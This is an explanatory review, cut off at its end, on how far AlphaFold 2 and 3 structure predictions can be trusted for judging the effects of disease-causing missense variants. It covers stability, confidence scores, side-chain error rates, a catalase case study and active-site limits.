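# How reliable are AlphaFold structure predictions for judging the functional effect of disease-causing mutations?

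## What a missense variant does and what AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. Proteins are chains built from twenty kinds of amino acids, and most fold into a compact shape that they need to function. Until a few years ago, finding that shape usually required an experiment, most often X-ray crystallography, and many proteins' shapes were still unknown. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) now offer more than 200 million predicted structures for free in the AlphaFold Database. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's predictions raised the share of residues (individual amino acids in a chain) in human proteins with a known or predicted structure from 48% to 76%.

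Sequencing a patient's genes often reveals a missense variant, a DNA change that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Clinical geneticists call such a variant pathogenic if it causes disease, benign if it does not, and of uncertain significance if nobody can yet tell. According to *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023), the clinical significance of the vast majority of missense variants seen in people is unknown. Laboratory experiments can settle a case, but they are slow. Ryan-Phillips, Henehan and colleagues note in *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* (2024) that only a handful of clinics worldwide can run the necessary tests for congenital myasthenic syndromes, a group of inherited muscle-weakness disorders. A free structure of the affected protein is an obvious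 alternative, but how much it can show depends on how the mutation causes harm.

### How one changed amino acid causes disease

All amino acids share the same backbone atoms and differ in their side chains, which make most of the specific contacts inside a protein and with other molecules. A missense variant swaps one side chain for another. Often this has little effect. When it does have one, the most common effect is that the mutant protein is less stable than the wild type, the usual version of the protein. For example, many of the variants that cause phenylketonuria, in which the body cannot break down the amino acid phenylalanine, make the enzyme phenylalanine hydroxylase unstable, and the cell destroys much of it.

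Biochemists express this kind of damage as ΔΔG, in kilocalories per mole. Let ΔG be the free energy it takes to unfold the protein. Then

ΔΔG = ΔG(wild type) − ΔG(mutant),

so that a positive value means a less stable mutant. (Some papers and programs use the opposite sign.) The share of molecules that are unfolded at any moment is 1/(1 + e^(ΔG/RT)), where RT is about 0.62 kcal/mol at body temperature. For a protein with a ΔG of 5 kcal/mol that comes to about 0.03%. A mutation with a ΔΔG of 3 raises it to just under 4%, more than a hundredfold, and in a cell that constantly clears away unfolded protein this can be enough to drain the supply. Yet 96% of the mutant molecules are still folded, quite possibly into the same shape as before. A perfectly accurate picture of the folded mutant could therefore show nothing wrong.

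Other variants have little effect on stability but damage the active site, the pocket of an enzyme where its chemical reaction takes place. In one form of Tay–Sachs disease, a histidine replaces an arginine in the active site of hexosaminidase A, an enzyme that breaks down a fatty substance in nerve cells. The enzyme still assembles but can hardly process that substance. A mutation can also disrupt a protein's contact with another molecule. One inherited form of high cholesterol comes from a single substitution in apolipoprotein B, the protein that attaches cholesterol-carrying LDL particles to their receptor on liver cells. The substitution weakens this attachment, so the cholesterol stays in the blood.

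Many proteins work by moving between shapes, and a variant can disrupt that movement. The cystic fibrosis variant Gly551Asp (aspartate in place of glycine at position 551) affects a chloride channel, which reaches the cell surface normally but rarely opens. Finally, a mutation can give a protein a new, harmful activity. In sickle-cell disease, a valine replaces a glutamate on the surface of haemoglobin and creates a sticky patch. Haemoglobin molecules that have released their oxygen then stack into long fibres, which bend the red blood cells out of shape. Each molecule on its own looks almost exactly like normal haemoglobin.

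The muscle acetylcholine receptor, the channel through which a nerve signal triggers muscle contraction, can fail in several of these ways. Ryan-Phillips and colleagues describe variants that leave less than a quarter of the normal number of receptors, variants that hold the channel open too long, and variants that let it close too soon. Treatments that help with one syndrome can harm patients with another. A doctor therefore needs to know how a variant causes disease as well as whether it is pathogenic, and a protein structure seems able to show how.

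### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2, the version used in most of the published work on variants, starts by searching large sequence databases for relatives of the input protein, mostly from other species. It lines them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. The lecture notes *AlphaFold* describe two signals in such an alignment, conservation and co-variation. Conserved positions rarely change, because mutations there would break the protein. Some pairs of positions co-vary. If position 47 tends to change whenever position 15 does, the two residues probably touch in the folded protein, and the second change makes up for the first.

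AlphaFold 2 can also use templates, which are experimental structures of similar proteins from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. It searches the archive for sequences that resemble the input and keeps the best four matches, according to the guide from NeSI, a New Zealand research-computing service. Templates are optional, and the alignment usually matters more.

The program then holds the evidence in two arrays of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of positions in the protein. A neural network called the Evoformer refines both arrays in 48 successive blocks, according to lecture slides from Princeton University (2026). This turns statistical hints about which residues touch into a consistent set of spatial relations. A second network, the structure module, converts the result into coordinates for every atom, including those in the side chains. AlphaFold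 2 then feeds its output back in and refines it over several rounds. Five versions of the network, trained from different random starts, give five slightly different structural models.

No step in this procedure computes an energy. Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* points out that the network produces a final, static structure without the optimisation algorithms that earlier methods relied on. The network does not compare the folded state with the unfolded one, and ΔΔG depends on that comparison.

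Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, which handles only proteins, it also accepts DNA, RNA, ions, chemically modified residues and ligands, the small molecules that bind to a protein. EMBL-EBI's *How does AlphaFold 3 work?* explains that, to handle these inputs, the program divides them into tokens, one for each standard amino acid or nucleotide and one for each atom of a ligand. A protein of 100 residues with a 20-atom ligand therefore makes 120 tokens. Researchers call AlphaFold 3 a co-folding model because it predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it.

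AlphaFold 3 also changed the final step, which now uses a diffusion module trained to restore atomic coordinates blurred with random noise. To make a prediction, the module starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the sequence. By default, it does this five times for each random seed. A smaller network, the Pairformer, replaced the Evoformer and uses less computation to process the alignment. But according to EMBL-EBI, AlphaFold 3 "still makes heavy use of co-evolutionary data" for proteins, so any limits the alignment puts on AlphaFold 2 largely carry over.

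AlphaFold 3 did not solve the problem of protein movement either. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* gives the example of cereblon, a human protein that helps to mark other proteins for destruction. Cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closes only when a ligand binds, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. If removing the ligand does not change the prediction, there is little reason to expect that a single substitution which shifts the balance between open and closed will change it.

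### Why one letter makes so little difference

For a protein of 300 residues, an alignment of 5,000 related sequences holds 1.5 million letters. A patient's missense variant changes one letter, in the top row, which lowers the frequency of the usual amino acid in that column by at most 0.02 percentage points. The database search also returns nearly the same sequences for the variant as for the wild-type protein, because it scores similarity over long stretches of sequence. The wild-type sequence itself will normally be among the results.

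The mutation has even less influence on the co-variation signal. The evidence that positions 15 and 47 touch comes from many sequences in which both have changed. The patient's variant changes only position 15, so it is one sequence in the alignment that doesn't fit the pattern, while thousands of others still support the contact.

The mutation still affects the prediction, because the top row of the alignment determines which side chain AlphaFold builds at each position. AlphaFold often places the mutant side chain on a backbone very close to the wild type's. Templates can also keep the prediction close to the wild type. According to NeSI, AlphaFold 2 discards any template identical to the input sequence or to part of it. A full-length mutant sequence differs from the wild type by one amino acid, so under that rule an experimental structure of the wild type can pass the filter and serve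 as a starting point for the mutant.

The alignment does contain information about harm. If a position has hardly changed in a billion years of evolution, there is reason to suspect that a substitution there is harmful. AlphaFold outputs only coordinates and estimates of their accuracy, so its predictions don't report this evidence.

AlphaFold 2's training barely penalises it for missing a small structural change caused by a mutation. The Princeton slides say it drew on more than 150,000 known structures, and a course from the Belgian research institute VIB says training mainly minimises the distance between each predicted structure and the corresponding one in the PDB. Suppose that a mutant and its wild type differ by half an ångström around the mutation. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre; a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.) A network that predicted the wild-type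 structure for both would score almost as well as one that predicted each correctly, because training compares each prediction with its own experimental structure and never scores the difference between mutant and wild type.

The most damaging mutations are also the least likely to be in the archive, because a protein that fails to fold will not usually form crystals. Buel and Walters (2022) make a similar argument in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?* They write that no database of structure-disrupting mutations exists, so AlphaFold 2 bases its predictions mainly on wild-type or related sequences.

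Proteins with two stable folds offer a rough check on this reasoning. Lauren Porter's team at the US National Library of Medicine tried AlphaFold on such proteins, and Chemistry World reported that the methods got only one of seven right among those new to the program. The parallel is loose because fold-switching is much rarer than ordinary missense variation. But fold-switching also changes a protein's structure much more than most variants do, so one would have expected it to be easier to catch.

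### Measuring a difference and measuring confidence

To compare two structures, researchers lay one over the other and compute the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between matching atoms:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N],

where each d is the distance between one pair of matching atoms and N is the number of pairs. A low RMSD means similar structures overall, but the average can bury a local change. If five residues in a protein of 300 each move by 3 Å, easily enough to wreck an active site, and the rest stay put, the RMSD over one atom per residue is about 0.4 Å. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, found a median RMSD of 0.6 Å between two crystal structures of the same protein with no mutation at all, only a different packing in the crystal. Studies of variants therefore often add a local measure. Ryan-Phillips and colleagues,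 for instance, averaged the displacement over the mutated residue and its five neighbours on either side, and again over everything within 5 Å of it.

AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT* explains that the score estimates how well the local distances in the model would agree with those in an experimental structure. Above 90, the backbone and side chains are typically both accurate. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right, but some side chains are misplaced. Below 70, confidence is low, and below 50, either the region has no fixed structure in nature or AlphaFold has too little information to predict it confidently.

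Terwilliger and colleagues checked the scores against crystal structures by measuring how far each residue's α-carbon, the central backbone atom, lay from its experimental position.

| pLDDT | Median error of the α-carbon | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The confidence score is informative, since the error grows at each step down. But even in the top band, one residue in ten is off by more than 2 Å, while the corresponding median difference between two crystal forms of the same protein is 0.3 Å. An error of 1 Å hardly affects the claim that a residue lies in a protein's core, but it can undermine a claim about a particular hydrogen bond, which is only about 3 Å long. Terwilliger and colleagues also cite a figure that AlphaFold models only 36% of residues in human proteins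 with very high confidence.

The definition of pLDDT gives little support for using it as a proxy for stability, although some researchers have proposed this. EMBL-EBI describes a clear counterexample, the human protein 4E-BP2, which has no fixed structure on its own and folds only when it binds its partner. AlphaFold 2 predicts the folded form with high confidence, and the bound structure was in its training set. The high pLDDT here reflects a shape the protein can adopt when bound, and reading it as stability would wrongly suggest that the protein is stably folded on its own.

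### The developers' caution and the three uses

Google DeepMind has said that "AlphaFold has not been validated for predicting the effect of variants", a statement quoted by Ryan-Phillips and colleagues. FEBS Network's *AlphaFold protein structure predictions*, an article by EMBL-EBI staff, adds that the program returns a folded structure even for a sequence with a destabilising mutation. The disclaimer on EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold*, a training course made with Google DeepMind, rules out any clinical use. The home page of the AlphaFold Database carried no such warning in November 2026. Some of the overconfidence in AlphaFold came from machine-learning enthusiasts, who "were quick to prophesy the end of structural bioinformatics", as the researcher Ivankov recalls in Skoltech's *AlphaFault*. He says AlphaFold's creators had promised only structures.

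Saying that AlphaFold is "not validated" for variants does not mean that it does not work on them. Ryan-Phillips and colleagues cite published studies on both sides, and part of the disagreement is because people mean different things by using AlphaFold on a variant.

Some researchers give AlphaFold the mutant sequence and compare the result with the wild-type prediction. Testing whether the difference between the two models matches the difference between the real proteins requires experimental structures of both the wild type and the mutant, or mutants whose stability or activity has been measured. The doubts about alignments and training all apply to this use. Pan, Portelli and colleagues (2025) state in *Harnessing AlphaFold and explainable AI to better characterise human missense variants* that AlphaFold struggles to model single substitutions.

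Pan and colleagues still use AlphaFold, but as a source of wild-type structures for other programs. In this approach, AlphaFold never receives the mutation. The researcher finds the affected residue on the predicted structure of the normal protein and looks at what surrounds it. Cambiotraining's *Mapping mutation effects onto structures* lists the places that tolerate mutation least: the core, the sites that bind ligands or DNA, and the surfaces that touch other proteins. Its worked example is the AlphaFold model of SLC52A2, a vitamin B2 transporter in which mutations can cause a childhood neurological disorder. The web server Missense3D automates part of this work. A user enters the protein, the position and the substitution, and the server can fetch the AlphaFold model and analyse the change on it. Programs that estimate ΔΔG also start from a wild-type structure. Two machine-learning methods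 for this, RaSP and ddMut, are much faster than the older modelling package Rosetta, according to the note to *AlphaFold and variant effect prediction with Amelie Stein* (2023), a podcast episode with a protein researcher at the University of Copenhagen.

AlphaFold's insensitivity to single amino-acid changes doesn't matter when the wild-type model is used only to see where a variant falls in the protein. The model does have to be accurate at that site, in the relevant conformation and with the relevant binding partners present. AlphaFold 2 models contain no metals, cofactors or ligands, according to the FEBS Network article, so an active site can look empty. This use of the model can be tested by comparing it with an experimental structure at the site, and then by checking whether variants at supposedly sensitive sites are in fact harmful.

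People may also mean AlphaMissense, a separate model that Google DeepMind adapted from AlphaFold and tuned on how common each variant is in human and primate populations. It gives every possible missense variant a pathogenicity score from 0 to 1 but does not output a mutant structure. Researchers test whether disease-causing variants get high scores and harmless ones get low scores by comparing the scores with laboratory measurements or with the clinical classifications in ClinVar, a public database of variants. These tests do not show whether AlphaFold's structures of mutant or wild-type proteins are accurate.

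EMBL-EBI notes that the AlphaFold Database displays AlphaMissense scores alongside its predicted structures. Since October 2026, the database has also linked individual residues to publications about them, including reports of experimentally studied mutations. It transfers these links from experimental structures in the PDB to the AlphaFold models. A visitor can therefore see a predicted wild-type structure, a pathogenicity score and a link to a paper on a real mutant in the same place, but none of these is a prediction of the mutant protein's structure.

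## Side-chain accuracy in 102 crystal structures and a bacterial catalase

Researchers who place a mutation on a predicted structure of the normal protein often conclude that the substitution breaks a side-chain interaction, such as a hydrogen bond or a salt bridge (an attraction between a positively and a negatively charged side chain). That conclusion depends on AlphaFold having placed the side chains correctly. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) introduced AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* and reported high side-chain accuracy where the backbone was accurate, using structures in the PDB as the standard. Terwilliger and colleagues instead compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with the X-ray data from which such structures are derived.

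### Why the comparison used density maps

To produce a crystal structure for the PDB, crystallographers compute a map of electron density from the X-rays a crystal scatters, then build an atomic model into that map. Where the map is faint, as it often is for side chains and loops, they partly have to guess where the atoms are. So when a prediction disagrees with a deposited model, the prediction could be more accurate, and some researchers had argued that this explained part of AlphaFold's apparent error.

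Checking both against the map is a fair test only if the map is not biased toward either, which is hard to arrange. X-ray measurements give the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, which is how its wave crests line up with those of the other beams. Crystallographers usually take the missing phases from a provisional model, and errors in that model leave traces in the map. A map computed using the deposited model would therefore tend to agree with it.

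The maps in this study are independent of the deposited models. They come from a companion paper by Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, which started from 215 protein structures released between December 2021 and June 2022, after AlphaFold 2's training data ended in April 2018. Other groups had solved all of them with a technique that crystallographers typically use when they have no similar structure, so the sample leans towards difficult proteins. The team discarded the phase information from that technique and used AlphaFold predictions as provisional models. It then repeatedly improved the map, rebuilt the model and predicted again with the rebuilt model as a template. This worked for 187 of the 215 structures.

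Terwilliger and colleagues tested the accuracy of the initial AlphaFold predictions, made without templates, in the 102 cases with the most reliable maps. Any bias left in the maps should favour AlphaFold, because the phases started from its predictions. The selection probably favours it too, because an average of 90% of residues had a pLDDT of at least 70 in the successful cases, against 50% in the failures.

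Even so, the deposited models fitted the maps much better. The average correlation with the map, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.86 for the deposited models and 0.56 for the predictions. Part of this gap comes from gentle warping across the whole molecule. When the team bent each prediction smoothly towards the deposited model, the predictions' average correlation rose to 0.67.

This warping matters little for most variants, because their effects depend on the immediate neighbourhood of the mutation. For α-carbons 4 to 8 Å apart, the predicted distance was typically off by only 0.1 Å, no more than the difference between two crystal forms of one protein. At around 50 Å, the error grew to 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal forms. AlphaFold 2 therefore usually predicts correctly which residues are neighbours, but it can be wrong even where its confidence is high. In a coral enzyme,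 AlphaFold gave residues 137 to 142 a pLDDT above 90, but their predicted backbone fitted the map poorly, while the deposited model fitted it very closely.

### Testing one side chain at a time

A predicted side chain can be in the wrong place because the backbone beneath it has shifted or because the side chain itself points the wrong way. To isolate the second problem, Terwilliger and colleagues grafted each predicted side chain onto the same residue of the deposited backbone, keeping its predicted orientation. They excluded residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those within 6 Å of a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, since crystal packing can push a side chain out of its usual position.

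They counted a predicted side chain as different if its atoms were more than 1.5 Å (by RMSD) from those in the deposited model. They counted it as contradicting the data if it also had less than a 1% probability of fitting the map as well as the deposited side chain.

Arginine 32 in the PDB entry 7vgm is an example of the second test. The team scaled the map to an average density of 0 and a typical variation of 1. The density averaged 2.8 at the deposited side chain and 0.1, practically empty space, at the predicted one, 3.9 Å away. The uncertainty at any one point was 0.8, but the side chain covered about four independent points, which reduces the uncertainty of the average to 0.8/√4 = 0.4. The difference of 2.7 is nearly seven times that, so the probability that the prediction really fits better is below one in ten billion.

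The same test on pairs of crystal structures, each pair showing one protein packed in two different ways, gave a baseline for ordinary variation.

| | AlphaFold 2 against the deposited structure | Two crystal forms of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD of α-carbons | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| Side chains that differ by more than 1.5 Å | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that contradict the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

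The true error rate lies somewhere between 7% and 20%. The lower figure is a minimum, because a wrong side chain can go undetected where the map is unclear. The upper figure includes some side chains that are not really wrong, because many side chains switch between several positions, and a crystal structure and a prediction may each show a different one. *AF2χ* (2025) describes a method that uses AlphaFold 2's internal side-chain representations to predict a distribution of angles for each side chain, and these distributions agree well with nuclear magnetic resonance measurements. But ordinary variation can't account for most of the mismatch, because two crystal forms of one protein disagree only about a third as often as a prediction and a crystal structure do.

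Terwilliger and colleagues also considered whether grafting had created the errors. A side chain could look wrong because the deposited backbone was slightly off, or because the predicted and deposited backbones had different shapes at that residue. Excluding the residues where either seemed likely lowered the 20% to 17 or 18% and left the 7% unchanged.

Judging by a single protein, excluding crystal contacts makes a real difference. McKay, Cheng and Tanner (2023) solved the protein in two crystal forms in *Crystal structure of domain of unknown function 507 (DUF507)*. AlphaFold placed 65% of its side chains within 1 Å of one of the crystal structures. Most of those that missed by more than 2 Å were on charged surface residues, and many of these touched a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Crystal contacts do not explain every error, however. In both crystal forms, arginine 47 makes salt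 bridges to two glutamates, and the AlphaFold model shows neither. Anyone judging a substitution of that arginine from the prediction alone would overlook both bonds.

### Functional residues and confidence

Averages over a whole protein include many residues of little interest to researchers, so Terwilliger and colleagues listed the 733 residues named in the 49 publications that describe the 102 structures. AlphaFold's predictions for 53 of them (7%) contradicted the X-ray data, the same rate as for residues in general.

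The result gives no evidence that AlphaFold is especially accurate at functional residues, the sites that matter most. Evolution constrains these residues, which could help AlphaFold because it relies on evolutionary evidence, but residues that hardly ever change also provide little co-variation. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that the two effects may cancel out. With 733 residues, sampling error alone allows a true rate from about 5% to 9%, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference. "Named in the paper" is also a loose definition of functional, and the 733 are not a clean set of catalytic residues.

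The pLDDT is a better guide to where the errors are. The α-carbon errors given earlier for each confidence band concern only the backbone. For side chains, Terwilliger and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's own estimates, which use χ₁, the angle of rotation around the side chain's first bond. An error of 40° or more in χ₁ typically moves the side chain by over 1.5 Å.

| pLDDT | Side chains with χ₁ off by at least 40° | Share of residues in the 102-structure test | Share of residues in human proteins |
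|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 7% | 86% | 36% |
| 70 to 90 | 30% | 12% | 22% |
| Below 70 | no estimate given | 2% | 42% |

For residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, DeepMind's rates give an expected error rate of about 10% when weighted by the test's mix of pLDDT scores and about 16% when weighted by the mix in human proteins. The 102 structures therefore overstate AlphaFold's accuracy for the typical human protein, although predictions for sites with a pLDDT above 90 should be about as accurate in both groups.

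Models from the AlphaFold Database were no closer to the deposited structures than the team's own predictions. The database had models, built with templates, for 81 of the proteins, and the median RMSD was 1.15 Å for both sets.

### The chance that a whole site is right

An argument about how a mutation disrupts an active site usually depends on several side chains at once. If each has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error among five is

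1 − (1 − p)⁵.

A site of five side chains would contain at least one error 30% of the time if p = 7%, and 67% of the time if p = 20%. At the 30% error rate for a pLDDT between 70 and 90, this rises to 83%. The same calculation for two crystal forms of one protein, with rates of 2% and 6%, gives 10% and 27%, so a crystal structure doesn't guarantee correct side chains either.

The errors are probably not independent. Side chains in a site pack against each other, and one that points the wrong way can take up its neighbour's space or leave it without a bonding partner. In 7vgm, arginine 32 is one of four functional residues in the same small region that all contradict the data. A ligand or metal ion missing from the prediction could also disturb everything around it. If errors cluster, they affect fewer sites, with several errors in each. If all five side chains were always right or wrong together,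 the chance of a faulty site would be only 7% or 20%, so the 30% and 67% are better read as upper estimates for a site with average error rates.

As with backbone errors, how much side-chain errors matter depends on the claim. They matter far more for a claim about a particular hydrogen bond than for one about whether a residue lies in the core. Paul Adams, who worked on the study, made a similar distinction in a Berkeley Lab article. Adams considers the models very useful for broad comparisons between proteins, but sees no substitute for experimental data when a drug designer needs to know how side chains are arranged around a ligand.

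### AlphaFold 3 and side chains in general

These figures are for AlphaFold 2. *To pack or not to pack* (Vangaru and Bhattacharya, 2025) compared it with AlphaFold 3 on 137 proteins from two rounds of CASP, a recurring test in which groups predict structures that are not yet public.

| | CASP14: AlphaFold 2 | CASP14: AlphaFold 3 | CASP15: AlphaFold 2 | CASP15: AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-chain RMSD, all residues | 1.07 Å | 1.04 Å | 0.90 Å | 0.95 Å |
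| Core residues only | 0.66 Å | 0.64 Å | 0.58 Å | 0.60 Å |
| Surface residues only | 1.26 Å | 1.25 Å | 1.11 Å | 1.16 Å |
| Residues with all side-chain angles within 20° | 46.0% | 47.4% | 53.9% | 53.8% |

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are nearly equal in side-chain accuracy. AlphaFold 3's small lead in CASP14 may come from having trained on some of the experimental structures it was tested on, because that round took place in 2020 and its training data run to September 2021. It has no lead in CASP15, held in 2022. AlphaFold 3 also places more atoms too close together. In CASP15, it averaged about eight pairs per protein closer than 90% of the normal contact distance, compared with two for AlphaFold 2.

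AlphaFold predicts side chains in the core about twice as accurately as those on the surface. This helps in explaining variants that destabilise a protein by disturbing its core, but the predictions are less reliable for surface salt bridges, such as the ones McKay and colleagues found missing.

Vangaru and Bhattacharya tried eight programs that specialise in placing side chains on a given backbone. The newer ones did well on experimental backbones, but on AlphaFold's backbones they rarely improved on the side chains AlphaFold had already placed.

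A much larger survey by Lyu, Du and colleagues (2025), *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold*, covered more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures, with both versions of AlphaFold. It found that AlphaFold assigned the wrong partner in nearly one-third of interactions between side chains. This figure can be higher than a 20% error rate for individual side chains because an interaction needs both to be right. If each were wrong 20% of the time, independently, 36% of pairs would contain an error. The two measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but both are reasons to treat any single predicted contact with caution.

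AlphaFold 3's clearest advantage is in complexes, where it can place side chains that AlphaFold 2 gets completely wrong. *Discovery of three novel neutralizing antibody epitopes on the human astrovirus capsid* (2025) compared a new crystal structure of an antibody fragment bound to a virus protein with predictions from both. AlphaFold 2 misplaced the fragment, while AlphaFold 3 placed it correctly, with highly accurate side-chain contacts. However, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, and the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate models.

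### Four natural substitutions in a catalase

All of this evidence concerns how well AlphaFold reproduces a protein whose sequence matches the experiment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a substitution. *AlphaFold 3 accurately models natural variants of Helicobacter pylori catalase KatA* (Gomez and Baylink, 2025) examines that effect in an enzyme from a stomach bacterium. KatA protects the bacterium from oxidative damage by breaking down hydrogen peroxide. It consists of four identical chains of 505 amino acids, each with its own active site.

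Crystal structures of KatA existed for only one strain of the bacterium. Gomez and Baylink collected 1,931 KatA sequences and identified four positions where two amino acids are common. A second strain, SS1, differs from the first at all four: it has valine instead of isoleucine at position 234, tyrosine instead of histidine at 237, phenylalanine instead of tyrosine at 255, and glutamate instead of aspartate at 421. They solved the crystal structure of the SS1 enzyme at 1.87 Å resolution. They then used the public AlphaFold 3 server to generate three models from its sequence, specifying four chains and changing no other settings.

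The models matched the crystal structure closely, with an RMSD of about 0.27 to 0.29 Å over 488 α-carbons. Gomez and Baylink judged that all four side chains had the right pose. At positions 234 and 255, the models differed from the crystal structure by about as much as its two chains differ from each other, so no prediction could be expected to match it more closely.

This is a real success, but the test was easy. Valine is isoleucine with one carbon fewer, phenylalanine is tyrosine without its hydroxyl group, and glutamate is aspartate with one carbon more. Only the change from histidine to tyrosine is larger, and that residue sits at the mouth of a channel, where it has room to move. It moves so much that its position is unclear even in the crystal. Gomez and Baylink acknowledge that an experienced structural biologist could reasonably have predicted all four poses, and that AlphaFold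 3 had probably trained on the four published structures from the other strain. Those older structures are as close to the SS1 crystal structure overall as the AlphaFold 3 models are, so a researcher who swapped four side chains by hand in one of them might well have been just as accurate.

Another reason for caution in applying the result to disease is that both amino acids at each position are common in nature and the SS1 enzyme works. A pathogenic variant is usually rare and by definition does damage, which a prediction would have to capture. The catalase study shows that AlphaFold 3 can place a new side chain correctly in a well-known structure that the substitution hardly disturbs, but it provides little evidence about substitutions that alter the structure more.

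### What happens with the wrong number of chains

Gomez and Baylink then deliberately made mistakes that a non-specialist might make. Adding a stray tryptophan to either end of the sequence had no noticeable effect. Asking for one, two or three chains instead of four did not change the overall fold (RMSD 0.27 to 0.30 Å), but it did put some side chains in the wrong place.

The main error was at glutamate 421. In the crystal structure, it forms a 2.73 Å hydrogen bond with arginine 28 of a different chain. The two-chain model lacks that arginine, and the glutamate points instead towards a histidine in its own chain. Its atoms were off by 2.11 Å, whereas their positions differed by 0.07 Å between the two chains of the crystal structure. The one-chain model also misplaced the glutamate, but in a different way. A ready-made one-chain AlphaFold model of the SS1 enzyme, displayed in the protein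 database UniProt, misplaced it too, despite a pLDDT above 90 at that residue.

The number of chains explains only part of the error. Glutamate 421 was consistently the hardest of the four sites to predict, with an error of about 1.1 Å in most models. When the team entered the older strain's sequence with only this substitution and correctly specified four chains, the predicted hydrogen bond was still too long, at 3.14 Å. But the largest error came from a wrong chain count, which is an easy mistake to make because users set the number of copies on the server, and someone who doesn't know it may leave it at one.

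For interpreting variants, the missing neighbour matters more than the misplaced side chain. In a one-chain model, residue 421 appears to lie on the surface with nothing important nearby. A geneticist might conclude that a mutation there is harmless, but the residue helps to hold the four chains together. The high pLDDT doesn't rule out this mistake, because it measures confidence in the local structure of the modelled chain, not in its contacts with chains the user left out. In a more drastic case from Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, a protein's two chains swap parts with each other, but AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain.

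### Catalytic and metal-binding sites

There seems to be no count like the 53 out of 733 for AlphaFold 3, and none for either version that covers only catalytic or metal-binding residues. The available evidence about active sites is indirect.

The largest set comes from *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026). Mac1 is part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein and a possible target for antiviral drugs. The study used crystal structures of 557 different small molecules in Mac1's active site, none of them previously public. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of their true position, but it usually missed changes in the shape of the pocket. In 19 structures, a short stretch of backbone flips over. AlphaFold 3 predicted this flip in 4 of them, and also in 8 cases where it doesn't happen. In another 20 structures,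 a loop swings out by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that contacts in the crystal may be partly responsible for the unusual shapes. As with cereblon, the results give little reason to expect that AlphaFold 3 would capture a change of shape caused by a substitution.

In *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand-induced domain motion in enzymes*, Yu, Bekar-Cesaretli and colleagues modelled 82 enzymes whose active site forms only when two parts of the protein close around a ligand. They modelled each enzyme with and without its ligand, and the results depended heavily on how many structures of each form were already in the PDB. This fits the catalase result, where AlphaFold 3 had good structures to learn from.

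AlphaFold 3 can include metal ions, but the user has to specify which metal and how many ions, as both *SuperMetal* (2025) and *PrOMet* (2026) point out. If a mutation destroys a zinc site and the user requests one zinc ion, the output will still contain one. Tests of metal placement mostly measure whether the program finds the right site. *Multivalent ion binding site identification with structure-based deep learning* (2026) scored AlphaFold 3 on which residues lie close to a predicted ion. A predicted structure could do well on that measure with one of the metal-binding side chains turned the wrong way. The paper also warned that some of the test proteins had probably been in AlphaFold 3's training data.

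Researchers nevertheless use such models to judge whether an enzyme works. *The afterlife of a horizontally transferred gene* (2026), a study of protein-cutting enzymes in wild relatives of barley, measured three distances between four active-site residues in AlphaFold 3 models and tested whether they differed between probably functional and probably non-functional enzymes. If AlphaFold 2's error rates of 7% and 20% carry over to AlphaFold 3, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four side chains is misplaced is 25% or 59%, respectively. A misplaced side chain can easily change a distance by more than an ångström, enough to hide a real difference or create a false one.

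AlphaFold can also predict practically the same structure for active and inactive enzymes. *Resolution of physics and deep learning-based protein engineering filters* (2025) used AlphaFold 3 to model active and inactive variants of a fat-splitting enzyme together with the molecules it acts on. The variants' active-site backbones differed by less than 0.18 Å, and the models could not be used to tell the two groups apart.

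## Kinase active sites and the removal of their binding residues

Protein kinases are enzymes that transfer a phosphate group from ATP to another protein, which often switches that protein on or off. Mutations in human kinases cause many cancers and a number of inherited diseases. Most kinases switch between an active and an inactive shape, and the residues around the active site have different neighbours in each. A model can therefore closely match a real structure of a kinase and still be the wrong model for judging a mutation.

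### What an active kinase looks like

A kinase domain has two lobes, and ATP binds in the cleft between them. To define the active shape, *AlphaFold2 models of the active form* (Faezov and Dunbrack, 2023) compares 40 structures of kinases bound to a substrate (the protein that receives the phosphate) or a substrate mimic.

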